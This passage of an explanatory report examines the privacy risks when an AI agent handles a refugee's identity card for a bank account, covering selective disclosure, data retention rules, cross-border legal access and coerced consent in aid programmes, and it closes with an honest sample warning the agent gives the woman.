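The operator may send this information to an AI developer and a cloud company, and each can keep a copy. Any of the three may be in another country, where the woman has few legal rights and no lawyer. Storing the data in the country where she lives doesn't necessarily stop foreign governments from obtaining it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, US authorities with a valid legal order can demand data that a US provider controls, even if the data is on a server abroad. A court may also forbid the provider to tell her.

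### What each protection can do

Collecting less is the most reliable protection, because nobody can leak a record that doesn't exist or force anyone to hand it over. An earlier payroll system for the Afghan police held names, ranks and bank details but no biometrics. A later system added fingerprints, iris scans, religion and personal details of extended family members. But collecting less has limits. The British leak shows that appearing on a list can be enough to put someone in danger.

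Selective disclosure lets a person prove one fact without showing the whole document. In a common design, the issuer calculates a code for each fact:

h = H(r, c)

Here c is the fact, such as a date of birth, r is a long random number, and H is a hash function that is impractical to reverse. The issuer signs the list of codes. To prove one fact, the holder reveals its c and r, and the relying party recalculates the code h and checks that it is on the signed list. Without the random number, a shop could find the holder's birthday almost instantly by trying all of the roughly 36,500 dates in the past century.

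However, if she shows the same signed list to two shops, they can tell that she is the same customer. The issuer can prevent this by giving her many single-use credentials. Hiding who the issuer is is harder. A refugee agency's signature reveals that she is probably a refugee, even if she discloses only that she is over 18. A plastic registration card can't do any of this, so the agency would have to issue a digital credential.

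Using a different identifier for each service, like the pseudonyms described earlier, makes it harder to combine records. But it doesn't help if the services also collect the same phone number or fingerprints. The Bangladeshi passport office found its applicant in the refugee database by his fingerprints.

Storing documents on the person's own device keeps them off the operator's servers, as long as the agent doesn't upload them. Many agents use AI models that run elsewhere, so a photograph of the card may leave the phone as soon as the agent reads it. A small program on the phone could read the card instead and send only the details the form requires. The phone is still at risk from thieves and police, and the woman shares hers with her brother. The Afghan scanners were dangerous because they kept records locally.

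With short retention, the operator might delete the card a day after the bank confirms receipt. This limits what a later thief or court could obtain, but it doesn't remove copies that others already have. A court can also stop the deletion. In May 2025 a US judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but until then users who deleted a chat could not be sure it was gone.

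The last protection is to separate the organisation that checks the document from the one that does business with the person. An identity service could examine the woman's card and tell her landlord only that it has checked who she is, so the landlord would never hold a copy. Similarly, UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* for refugees in Bangladesh says that aid groups may use its system to verify a refugee's identity but don't receive the refugee's biometrics. However, the checking service holds many people's documents, which makes it an attractive target. A government that can demand records from both organisations can also combine them.

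### What a bank has to keep

None of these techniques removes a bank's duty to keep records. FATF's standards require financial institutions to keep customer due diligence records for at least five years after the relationship ends. Under the US identification rule, a bank must keep the identifying details it collected from a customer for five years after the account closes.

The US rule requires the bank to keep a description of any document it relied on, but not a copy. The agent can therefore ask whether the woman may show her card at a branch instead of uploading it, although the bank may copy it anyway. The EU regulation that applies from July 2027 also requires banks to keep records for five years. That period can start when a bank refuses a customer, so the bank may have to keep the record of an unsuccessful application even if the applicant asks for it to be deleted.

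Avoiding banks may not spare people identity checks for long. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) proposes requiring US issuers of payment stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, to run customer identification programmes too.

An agent's operator usually has no duty to keep its copy of the card unless it is itself a regulated financial firm. It can and should delete that copy much sooner than the bank can.

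### Consent when food or wages depend on it

UNHCR's 2015 data protection policy requires consent to be free, specific and informed. Yet The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reports that 300 to 400 refugee families in Bangladesh lost food aid and other services after refusing to give their biometrics. UNHCR argued that biometrics prevent fraud and help keep donors' confidence while the aid operation is short of money. The campaign group Privacy International objected that people can't choose freely if they may lose life-saving services by refusing.

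In its privacy notice, UNHCR now cites its mandate, not consent, as its basis for processing refugees' data, and warns that objecting may lead to deregistration and the loss of aid. This is arguably more honest than asking refugees for consent they can't realistically refuse. But without consent as a safeguard, refugees need strict limits on who can use their data and for what.

The same problem arises with wages and housing. If an employer pays workers only through an app that tracks their location, or a landlord won't show a room until he has a copy of the applicant's card, tapping "I agree" is weak evidence of consent. A relying party that wants meaningful consent should offer another way to get the same service, such as showing the card in person. It should also ask separately about any use of the person's data that the service doesn't require, and it shouldn't penalize anyone who refuses.

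### Before the woman shares her card

The agent should warn the woman before she photographs her registration card. If she uploads the picture first, the operator may already have a copy by the time she reads the warning.

The agent can ask a bank whether it accepts this type of card without giving her name. If it does, the agent should find out how the bank stores and shares customers' data, and then tell her something like this:

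"The bank wants a picture of your refugee card. The card shows your name, face and date of birth, and anyone who sees it may realise that you are a refugee. The bank must keep a record for at least five years after you close the account, and the authorities may be able to demand it. I can't get the picture back once I send it. My operator will delete its copy tomorrow. You can show the card at a branch instead. If you do neither, you won't be able to open this account, but I can still help you look for a room."

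The agent should promise to delete the record only if its operator really deletes it, and it should say so if it can't find out who else may see the record. If the person may be in the country without permission, or fears that the authorities will contact the government she fled, she should speak to a legal aid group before she decides.

Her answer should apply only to that bank. The landlord can look at the card when they meet, without keeping a copy, unless the law requires one. The electricity company probably needs only an address and a payment, so the agent shouldn't offer the card.
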